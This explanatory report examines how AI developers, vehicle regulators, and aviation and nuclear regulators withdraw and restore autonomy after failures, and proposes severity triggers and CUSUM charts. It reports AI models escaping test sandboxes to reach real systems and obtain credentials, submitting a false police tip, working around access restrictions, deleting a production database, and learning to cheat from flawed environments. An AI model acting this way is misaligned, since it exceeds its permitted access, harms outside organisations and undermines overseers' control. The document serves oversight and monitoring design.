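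If the agent's report doesn't match the database, the company should stop crediting the agent with unverified successes, whether the cause was a lie or a bug. The company can restore that credit once it has checked those entries independently.

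## What have AI developers and regulators done after incidents?

Organisations that responded to incidents usually had to act before they knew the cause. Anthropic stopped a class of tests on the day it first found something suspicious, and California's vehicle regulator has twice restricted driverless cars within weeks of an incident. They differed in how much autonomy they withdrew and what they wanted to see before restoring it.

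### Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's first pause followed an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic started searching its own transcripts for similar incidents. It found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic was still revising its explanation of the cause in September, so the tests would have gone on much longer if it had waited for a full diagnosis.

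The earliest incidents occurred in April, and the models kept their autonomy for months afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents.

A trigger based on the failure rate might not have stopped the tests, because the three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in the worst incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had also learned that an environment it had believed to be sealed was open to the internet. Any further run there carried the same risk, even though the failure rate across all the tests was low.

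Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Customers could still use Claude. Released models have extra safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the actions in the July incidents.

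Before restarting its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and ran automated monitors over recent transcripts. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolated environments, but they did find configuration errors that models had used, without harming outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing those errors when it reported that the evaluations were running again, so it had evidently decided that the new protections were enough to restart.

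Outside partners had to accept new conditions too. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- run the tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- check in advance that the environment is secure and that the task can actually be solved
- tell the model what it may and may not do, as instructions and not as claims about its surroundings
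- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside its scope

For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic said it would work with the partner to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that went out of scope. This condition depends on the overseer's abilities, so it could go unmet even if the model behaved exactly as expected.

A long pause in testing would have protected outsiders from the tests, but it would also have created a safety risk, because the company would have learned less about its next model. Developers use these evaluations to find out what a model can do before they release it and to design safeguards to match.

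### Restarting training in parts

Anthropic resumed most of its training environments with a modified version of the new classifier. The company had changed it so that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. On 31 August, some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated classifier.

Anthropic also suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. If a model can score well only by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. To test how far this could go, the company trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports keeping a flawed environment out of training until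 it is fixed. But we can't tell from it how much of the July behaviour came from such flaws, because training a model only on flawed environments is an extreme case.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because the number of environments was growing faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and restored them one by one, each only after it was fixed. A repaired environment had to be certified again before it could be used in another training run.

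The rule was strict, but it depended on people taking the flags seriously. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### A wider cut for milder failures

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without authority. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It said that the cases found so far had minimal impact, and it considered them much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

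In one case, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

Although these failures were milder, Anthropic's response covered more tests. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the company had already disconnected some of its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations from the internet, and now did the same for every internal evaluation. This restriction was less severe than July's because the evaluations could continue offline. Anthropic may have had to include every evaluation because the new cases did not come from one kind of test. Some also occurred during the company's internal use of Claude, which a suspension limited to evaluations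 does not cover.

Anthropic said it would keep the restriction until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour, but it did not say what would count as confirmation. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and a company could reasonably decide that even this rate is too low for a model with open access to other people's websites.

The October findings came from a review that began in July, and Claude sent the false tip that month, before Anthropic had restarted its evaluations with the new protections. The October suspension is therefore not proof that the August safeguards had failed. Europa Press reports that in many of the cases Claude had been working on an ambiguous or impossible task. Anthropic had asked outside partners in August to rule out impossible tasks before testing, so the new cases may be better evidence of how widely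 Anthropic needed to apply that practice.

The UK AI Security Institute made a similar change after its own incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but, Anthropic notes, no longer is.

OpenAI also paused the training of one of its frontier models after several incidents involving outside websites, including those of the US government and the United Nations, Europa Press reports. By early September, it had also set up new monitoring tools. According to Fortune (2026), these should alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically trigger a pause if the teams cannot resolve the alert within that window.

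The advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to argue for a pause as a deadline approaches, because the activity stops unless somebody finds a reason to continue it. But the monitor has to detect the problem first, and a hurried reviewer can "resolve" an alert by dismissing it, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with flawed training environments.

Both companies paused or slowed some of their training and releases, but neither stopped developing models (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

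### Waymo loses the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

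The DMV was responding to a failure much like an earlier one. Waymo cars had driven into active construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June, TechCrunch reported that the company was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the latest halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was its second in 2026. The company had therefore already withdrawn and restored freeway service once before the latest failure.

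A second failure of the same kind is evidence about both the repair and the cars. Littlewood and Wright assumed no benefit from a repair whose effect was unknown, but after November the DMV had evidence that the measures taken since May might not have been enough.

MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing. It does not cover city streets. A week after the order, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week there, according to Fortune's November article.

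Waymo then went further than the DMV could require by stopping freeway rides in every market that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these markets as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority over construction zones in Phoenix, but a car that misjudges one in Burlingame may well misjudge one there too.

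In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The DMV could accept that figure and still justify the order, because cars that are very safe on average can handle one unusual situation badly, and here that situation puts people repairing freeways at risk. The DMV restricted the type of road, which left in place the autonomy that the company's record supported best.

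The DMV set no end date for the restriction, which stays until Waymo demonstrates to the department that it has taken effective corrective action. After what happened in May, a description of the fix is unlikely to be enough, and the DMV would presumably want evidence of how the cars behave around closures.

### Cruise loses its driverless permits

The DMV had been much harsher with another company three years earlier. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

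On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. The DMV had already asked Cruise that August to halve its driverless fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

The DMV gave several grounds for the suspension, including that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department's order, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a separate federal case that it had submitted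 a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

A regulator that learns how a car behaves mainly from its operator depends on the operator to report fully and honestly, much as the billing company depends on its agent's log. If Cruise had left out the most important part of one crash, the DMV had reason to question its other reports. Here, though, the company's honesty was in doubt rather than the software's, so better driving alone could not have settled the DMV's objection.

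The DMV said there was no set time for a suspension. It told Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement, and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In 2024 it returned to the roads with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

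The DMV took away all of Cruise's driverless operation but only part of Waymo's. The companies' different levels of candour may explain this, but so may the harm involved, since Cruise's crash left a woman seriously injured and Waymo's incidents injured nobody. Two cases are too few to determine how much each difference mattered.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Most companies that use AI agents have no regulator that could revoke a permit. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to a public account by its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it had been doing routine work in a test environment when it deleted a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups kept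 on that volume.

Officially, the agent had never had that much autonomy. PocketOS had created the access token for managing web domains, but the token also permitted deletions. An organisation that lists an agent's intended tasks can easily overlook what else the agent's credentials allow.

Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an older interface that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere, and that the company had since added the delay there. A mistaken deletion through that interface can now be cancelled before it takes effect.

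Railway's delay applies to everyone who uses the interface, including people, so Railway did not need to decide whether the agent was reliable or why it had acted as it did. The billing company could similarly hold every deletion for a day, which would cause little inconvenience because few customers need their records destroyed immediately. But a delay protects only against the kind of damage it was designed for, and an agent with a token that grants too much access could still send thousands of wrong invoices.

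### Which decisions followed a rule?

The withdrawals by Anthropic and the DMV differed most in what they left running.

| Case | Trigger | Withdrawn | Still allowed | How long | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Signs of unauthorised access in transcripts | Cybersecurity evaluations, higher-risk training environments | Customer use | Under six weeks for evaluations, longer for some training | New monitoring and isolation, with manual review for some training |
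| Anthropic, October 2026 | Unauthorised actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Offline evaluations | No end date | Confirmation that safeguards stop such actions |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Repeated entry into construction zones | Driverless freeway driving in California | City service | No end date | Proof of effective corrective action |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Injury to a pedestrian and disputed disclosure | All driverless driving in California | Testing with a safety driver | Permanent in practice | Requirements met to the DMV's satisfaction |

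The DMV acted under powers that existed before the incidents. It cited grounds from its regulations against Cruise, so the company could have known in advance that it might lose its permits for misrepresentation. But those grounds were general, such as an unreasonable risk to the public, and none specified how many failures would lead to a suspension or how long it would last. The DMV's finding that Waymo posed an "imminent hazard" was also a judgement about risk. California's written rules covered who could withdraw autonomy and for what sort of reason, and officials decided the rest case by case.

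Anthropic improvised its pause in July. Its accounts cite no earlier rule that required the stop, and during the pause it built the protections it needed before restarting. This approach is risky because the organisation that wants to resume also decides how much protection is enough, while work is piling up. Anthropic had avoided this problem in a different setting that spring. When it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job.

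A written rule covers only the systems its writers thought to include, so improvising had the advantage of letting Anthropic respond to a failure it had not planned for. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had put considerable effort into monitoring and containing its internal agents, but by its own account that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Railway's change was also a response to one event. OpenAI's 30-minute rule came after its July incident too, but it was written to cover future incidents, and it is the most specific trigger in any of these cases.

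### How little the public cases can prove

These cases cannot show how often companies withdraw autonomy after a failure, or how often they do nothing, because they include only incidents that became public. Most companies have no duty to announce that an agent failed or that they took away its permissions, and some will not know about the failure. Anthropic found its July incidents only because it looked for them, and it still had to correct its count when a fourth turned up.

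These cases are also poor evidence of which responses work. Anthropic introduced several protections at once, so even a long period without incidents would not show which of them helped. Waymo is the only case here in which a known type of failure returned after the company resumed service, but one relapse is not enough to estimate how common relapses are.

Anthropic could in principle learn more from its own tests, because it runs so many of them. If its models still went out of bounds in one run in 23,500, there would be a 5% chance of about 70,000 clean runs in a row. The six bad runs were not independent, since four of them affected the same organisation. If they are counted as three incidents, the same 5% chance applies to about 141,000 clean runs. While the tests are offline, Anthropic can learn little from clean runs about what the models would do with live access. It will have to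 restore some access under close watch to find out, before it has all the evidence it would like.

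## How do aviation and nuclear regulators withdraw and restore authority?

Anthropic and California's vehicle regulator settled most questions about withdrawing and restoring autonomy case by case. US aviation and nuclear regulators have faced similar questions for decades and have set more of the answers in advance through written rules. These rules govern how far an airliner may fly from an airport, whether a manufacturer may certify its own aircraft, and how closely inspectors watch a nuclear plant.

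### Flying further from an airport

When an engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the crew uses the other engine to divert to an airport. Regulators therefore limit how far the aircraft may be from an airport, measured in minutes of flying time on one engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows longer distances for aircraft whose engines rarely shut down in flight. The industry calls flights at these longer distances extended operations, or ETOPS.

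The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design standards for airliners, sets the requirements. To qualify on its service record, an aircraft-engine combination normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours worldwide, and its shutdown rate over the past 12 months must be low enough for the distance requested.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in | Chance of losing the other engine during the longest diversion |
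|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 16,700 |
| Over 180 minutes (here 330) | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 18,200 |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the remaining engine fails at the maximum rate and is unaffected by the first failure. On those assumptions, the stricter rates more than make up for the longer diversions.

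Approval also used to come in steps. According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2003), an aircraft normally needed at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes before it could move up to 180.

A single engine shutdown usually makes little difference. A fleet that flies a million engine-hours a year can have 20 shutdowns and still meet the 180-minute standard. The shutdown rate covers only the past 12 months, so neither earlier shutdowns nor earlier flying without a shutdown affects it.

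The manufacturers must keep the rate within limits once the aircraft is in service. ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, gives the same limit of 0.01 for aircraft approved beyond 180 minutes, except those with a special 207-minute approval for the North Pacific. If the rate exceeds the limit, the manufacturers must tell airlines what to change to bring it down. The permitted distance does not shorten automatically, but the FAA can order a shorter one.

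### The Trent 1000 engines

The FAA issued such an order in April 2018 for Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 Package C engines, which powered about a quarter of all 787s. The order cut these aircraft's ETOPS limit from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) and Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018).

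The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gives the reason. Several of these engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found many cracked blades. Rolls-Royce then found that certain compressor blades vibrated at high thrust under some conditions, which could gradually weaken them until they broke. When one engine shuts down, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust, possibly for hours, so one engine's failure made the other's more likely.

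The FAA cited no shutdown rate in its decision, and an average rate would have been a poor guide. The calculation in the table works only if the two engines fail independently, and here they did not. An AI agent and an automated reviewer built on the same model could also fail together, because an input that misleads one may well mislead the other.

The order took effect on 17 April and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA skipped the usual period for public comment because losing both engines could force a landing. The aircraft could still carry passengers, but only on routes that stayed closer to an airport. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 for each of the 14 affected US aircraft, for an hour's work revising the manual. The estimate excluded longer routes and cancelled flights, which probably cost much more.

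Nine days later, after Boeing revised its figures, the FAA replaced the limits with updated ones. It called both orders interim because Rolls-Royce was developing a modification, and said it might consider further rules once the modification was approved and available. The airlines therefore had no guarantee that the modification would restore the old limit. A separate order required repeated blade inspections, and the FAA later revised their timing.

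In January 2019 the FAA extended the restrictions to a related group of engines, Package B (FAA, 2019). The blades in these engines vibrated less severely, but the FAA still considered the engines unsafe for long diversions. An aircraft with one engine from each group had to meet both sets of limits.

### Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA lets some manufacturers issue these certificates on its behalf. At Boeing, a separate unit within the company does this.

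The FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Boeing kept building both aircraft, but the FAA issued the certificates itself. The FAA did not cancel Boeing's wider authorisation to act on its behalf, and renewed that authorisation for three years in May 2025.

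The FAA (2025) returned part of Boeing's authority to issue certificates on 29 September 2025. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's over the previous eight months. Boeing regained the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July.

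Having the regulator and the manufacturer approve aircraft in alternating weeks is a good way to test whether the manufacturer is ready to approve its own work. The aircraft came from the same factories in the same period, so if Boeing's staff had been more lenient than the FAA's, their findings should have differed, but the FAA's announcement included no numbers. A predictable schedule also lets a manufacturer save its best aircraft for the regulator's weeks. A billing company could avoid that problem by choosing at random which of its agent's changes a person reviews.

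The comparison can't reveal defects that both sets of inspectors miss. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the bolts meant to secure it were missing. The FAA had already taken over issuing certificates for these aircraft from Boeing, but it missed the defect because interior panels hid the place where the bolts should have been by the time the aircraft was finished.

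One of the FAA's reasons for returning the authority was to let its inspectors spend more time on the earlier stages of production, where the agency expects them to do the most good. Restoring a company's authority can improve oversight if it frees inspectors for more useful work.

### The nuclear Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to inspect each nuclear plant. The NRC grades inspection findings by their importance to safety, as Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high). It uses the same colours for the performance indicators that plants report every quarter. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), these results place each plant in one of the table's five columns.

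| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | An extra inspection of how the plant analysed and fixed the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection, including the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | A broad inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, and a written list of commitments |
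| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

One Red finding moves a plant straight to Column 4, however good its earlier record. In Columns 2 to 4, the operator normally keeps running the reactor without asking the NRC to approve each action. The main change is that inspectors check more of its work afterwards. In Column 4, the NRC may also issue orders. A plant in Column 5 must shut down, and the NRC decides whether to place a plant there by judgement rather than by counting findings.

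Findings used to count against a plant for at least four quarters. Since 2023 there has been no minimum, and each finding counts until the plant satisfies the follow-up inspection. If an indicator returns to Green before the inspection, the NRC opens a matching finding to keep the problem on the record.

Leaving Column 4 takes longer. The operator's commitments go into a letter, which should be as clear and objective as possible, and the plant stays in the column until the NRC has verified them. According to the manual, real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves the column, the NRC may continue some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of direct inspection, to watch for a relapse.

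The NRC's fixed rules sometimes produce odd results because a finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors present it. In one of the manual's examples, a plant resolves a Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter, and inspectors identify another problem in March. When the NRC later grades that problem Yellow too, it treats both findings as open on 1 January and puts the plant in Column 4. If the inspectors had finished in April, the plant would have been in Column 3.

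The NRC can depart from the prescribed response in rare cases, but its executive director must approve the departure, inform the commissioners and publish the reasons. The plant stays in the same column even if the NRC's response changes, so officials can use their judgement without hiding how the plant performed.

### The changes of 2026

Before 2026, three White results in one area of performance put a plant in Column 3, as a single Yellow did. Mirela Gavrilas (2025), then the NRC's executive director, proposed ending the three-White rule in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*. She argued that each White finding should get the oversight its own importance deserves, without adding up to something more serious. She also proposed that White findings a plant identifies itself should no longer affect its column, although inspectors would still check the repair.

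The commissioners approved both changes in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), and the NRC added them to its manual in May. Two of the five commissioners did not support the change to how White findings add up (NRC, 2026, *Commission Voting Record*).

They disagreed partly about what it meant that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015. Gavrilas took this as support for dropping the rule. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that the programme might be working as intended. Both views fit the fact, since a threshold that no plant crosses may be unnecessary or an effective deterrent. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, called the change premature because three White findings might become a better sign of real trouble if plants' own discoveries no longer counted.

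Some evidence supports paying attention to patterns of small failures. Gavrilas cites an earlier NRC review of plants whose findings repeatedly had similar types of cause, such as human performance. These plants were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year. The NRC still tracks such patterns separately, but its thresholds are high, such as 20 findings related to human performance.

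The matrix also depends on inspectors finding problems. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC has approved cutting safety inspection resources by about 38%. If inspectors find fewer problems as a result, more plants could stay in Column 1 without being any safer.

### What penalties do to reporting

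Operators have less reason to look for problems if each discovery brings more inspections and bad publicity. Gavrilas presented the new treatment of White findings mainly as a way to fix this. Her staff estimated that operators had identified only about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024 themselves, though the old inspection reports did not always make clear who had identified the problem.

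Gavrilas also listed drawbacks. The NRC could miss a decline in performance if it no longer counts self-identified findings together with the others, and operators may argue over who found a problem first. Plants must already look for such problems, so they may not need a reward for doing so. The NRC has used the new rule only since May, which is too short a time to show whether plants report more problems.

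An older exemption goes further. If an operator voluntarily looks for and promptly fixes an old design flaw that routine checks would probably have missed, the NRC can leave the finding out of the matrix, even if it is Red. The flaw must not reflect how the operator works now. The exemption keeps the operator from being treated as a poor performer, but the NRC still inspects the repair and publishes how serious the flaw was.

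US aviation offers similar protection to individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people can report without identifying themselves to the FAA. The FAA's regulations bar it from using these reports to punish people, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source. It can then put the violation on the person's record, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and does not show that the person is unqualified or incompetent. The person must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

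NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but the total does not show how many people would have reported without the protection. Some may report mainly out of concern for safety, and others in case the FAA finds out what happened. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean more danger or greater willingness to report.

A company that deploys AI agents can expect its staff to have similar incentives. If the billing agent loses its autonomy after every reported mistake, employees who rely on it to finish their work may stop reporting minor mistakes. That would make the agent's whole record less reliable, just as unnoticed failures do. An agent could also learn to hide failures if its developer trains it on tasks where admitting one lowers its score.

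The company can protect people who report failures and still restrict the agent. Rolls-Royce's disclosure about its blades led to restrictions within days, since passengers faced the same danger no matter who had discovered it. The billing company could likewise tighten review of the agent's work after an employee reports a failure, while promising not to count the report against the employee or their team.

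### Where the comparison with AI fails

An engine shutdown is easy to recognise and count, but AI agents fail in many more ways, and people may disagree about whether an unwanted action was a failure. A failure rate per 1,000 hours means little until a company has decided what counts as a failure and can be fairly sure of noticing one.

Engines also wear in ways that engineers understand. Rolls-Royce could identify the vibration that was damaging its blades, and airlines could check them for cracks before one broke. Investigators have no equally dependable way to find a fault inside an AI model before it causes harm. Even after the 2026 incidents, Anthropic could not trace its models' biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

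The biggest difference may be how quickly AI models change. An aircraft type can fly for decades with much the same engines, so one year's shutdown rate is a reasonable guide to the next year's. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new version may behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulation. A 12-month average across the old and new versions would then not accurately describe either one.

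AI agents can build up an operating record much faster than aircraft, but this helps only a little. A company running 1,000 copies of an agent day and night would reach 250,000 hours in less than 11 days. But those hours might consist of very similar tasks, and 11 days would leave little time for slow or unusual problems to appear.

The FAA's rules for new aircraft are more useful here, because they don't require a long service record. In 1994 it set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could get 180-minute approval as soon as it entered service. The FAA now has a general procedure for this, in which the manufacturer runs the engine through a long test and then takes it apart to inspect it. The manufacturer also flies maximum-length diversions, including some on one engine, with serious failures in other systems. Another route combines most of these tests with 15,000 engine-hours of service,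 6% of the usual amount.

Under both routes, the manufacturer must show what it has changed to prevent a repeat of relevant problems from its earlier aircraft. An AI developer could likewise test each new model on the situations in which earlier models failed, whatever else it decides about the earlier models' record.

The schemes for Boeing and nuclear operators may carry over to AI more easily, because regulators use them to judge organisations. A developer's record of finding, reporting and fixing failures remains relevant when it releases a new model. But these schemes rely on outside inspectors. The NRC keeps at least two at every nuclear power site, while most companies that deploy AI agents have none.

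## Which events should trigger tighter review?

A company with no outside inspectors has to decide for itself which events should bring back review. It could act on a single event above a severity line, such as the destruction of customer records. It could wait until the agent's failure rate passes a limit, much as the FAA limits the rate of engine shutdowns for long-distance flights. Or it could act on a warning sign before any damage occurs, such as the agent trying to delete a table it has no permission to touch. The NRC's Action Matrix considers both the severity and the number of findings, so one Red finding has the same effect as two Yellow ones.

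### One severe event

Some failures are so harmful that a company should not wait for a second one. A severity trigger lets it act after the first, even if the agent's average failure rate is low. Anthropic did this when it stopped its cybersecurity tests in July.

The company has to decide in advance what counts as severe. When Anthropic compared Claude Code's auto mode with manual approval, it graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because a requested deletion isn't the agent's failure. The billing company could count any action as severe if it scores 7 or higher and nobody asked for it.

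Tighter review should depend on the damage an action would normally cause, since the actual damage is partly luck. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would then face tighter review even though Railway recovered the data.

Harm that builds up in small steps can stay below the threshold for tighter review. If the billing agent overcharges 5,000 customers by a dollar each, no single overcharge looks serious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how well reviewers spot violations made up of several permitted steps. Reviewers who saw a statement of an action's consequences approved 22 of 80 such violations, compared with 29 of 80 for reviewers using a different interface. When a violation depended on links between several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. A company that grades each action separately will probably miss many such failures.

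Severe failures are easier to notice than minor ones because somebody usually suffers. Even so, some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months.

### Counting failures with a CUSUM chart

A limit on the failure rate can catch an agent whose failures are individually tolerable but too frequent. The simplest version is to count failures in each calendar month. But two failures a day apart can fall in different months, and the company may have to wait weeks for the next count.

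The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced for factories in 1954, avoids both problems by updating a score after every result. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to surgery, where the risk of death varies from patient to patient.

To set up a chart, the billing company chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1 in 1,000 changes, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 100. It then follows five steps:

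1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each failure, add 2.30. This is the natural logarithm of 0.01/0.001, because a failure is ten times as likely at the unacceptable rate.
3. After each success, subtract about 0.009. The logarithm of 0.99/0.999 is −0.009, because a success is slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate.
4. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, here 4.

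Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, so a score of 4 means that the results since the score was last zero are about 55 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. This does not mean the odds are 55 to 1 that the agent is bad, because the score covers only the most suspicious recent stretch of what may be a very long record.

After the billing agent's 1,000 successes, its score is zero. Destroying the records raises it to 2.30, too low to set off an alarm. A second failure sets off the alarm if it comes after at most 66 more successes. Three failures set it off if there are at most 321 successes between the first and the last. If 255 successes in a row follow the first failure, the score returns to zero and that failure no longer counts.

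A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a bad agent. The averages in the table follow from the five steps, assuming that changes are independent and the score starts at zero.

| Threshold | Fewest failures that set off the alarm | Average changes before an alarm at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Average changes before an alarm at a failure rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
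| 2 | One | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | Two, with at most 177 successes between them | About 7,100 | About 220 |
| 4 | Two, with at most 66 successes between them | About 13,800 | About 265 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 makes false alarms about 14 times rarer, while detection takes less than three times as long. According to Steiner and colleagues, of all scoring schemes with the same average time between false alarms, this one takes the least time on average to detect the unacceptable rate.

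The extra delay can still be expensive. At a threshold of 4, an agent that fails once in 100 changes will fail about 2.7 times on average before the alarm. If each failure costs $40,000, the company loses about $106,000, compared with $40,000 if it acts on the first failure. A CUSUM chart with this threshold is therefore better suited to cheap failures, such as mistyped addresses, and the company would also want a severity trigger for destroyed records.

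### Why a clean record earns no credit

The agent's score has a floor at zero by design, so it is the same after 10,000 successes as it was at the start. Without the floor, 1,000 successes would lower the score to about −9. If the agent then became unreliable, it would take at least six failures to set off the alarm instead of two.

*Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) compared a CUSUM chart with a popular surgical chart whose score has no lower limit. In one simulated case, a surgeon's patients died at the expected rate of 10% until six died in a row, shortly before the 100th patient. At the 100th patient, the CUSUM score was over its limit in every simulation, but the other chart's score was over its limit in only 32%, because credit from earlier successes offset the deaths.

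The chart gives no credit for earlier successes because it is meant to detect an agent that has changed, for example after a model update, and successes from before the change are no evidence of how the agent performs now. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the billing agent's 1,000 successes were strong evidence that it was sound, because that calculation assumed that the agent stayed the same. The company can still consider the earlier record after an alarm, when it investigates whether anything has changed.

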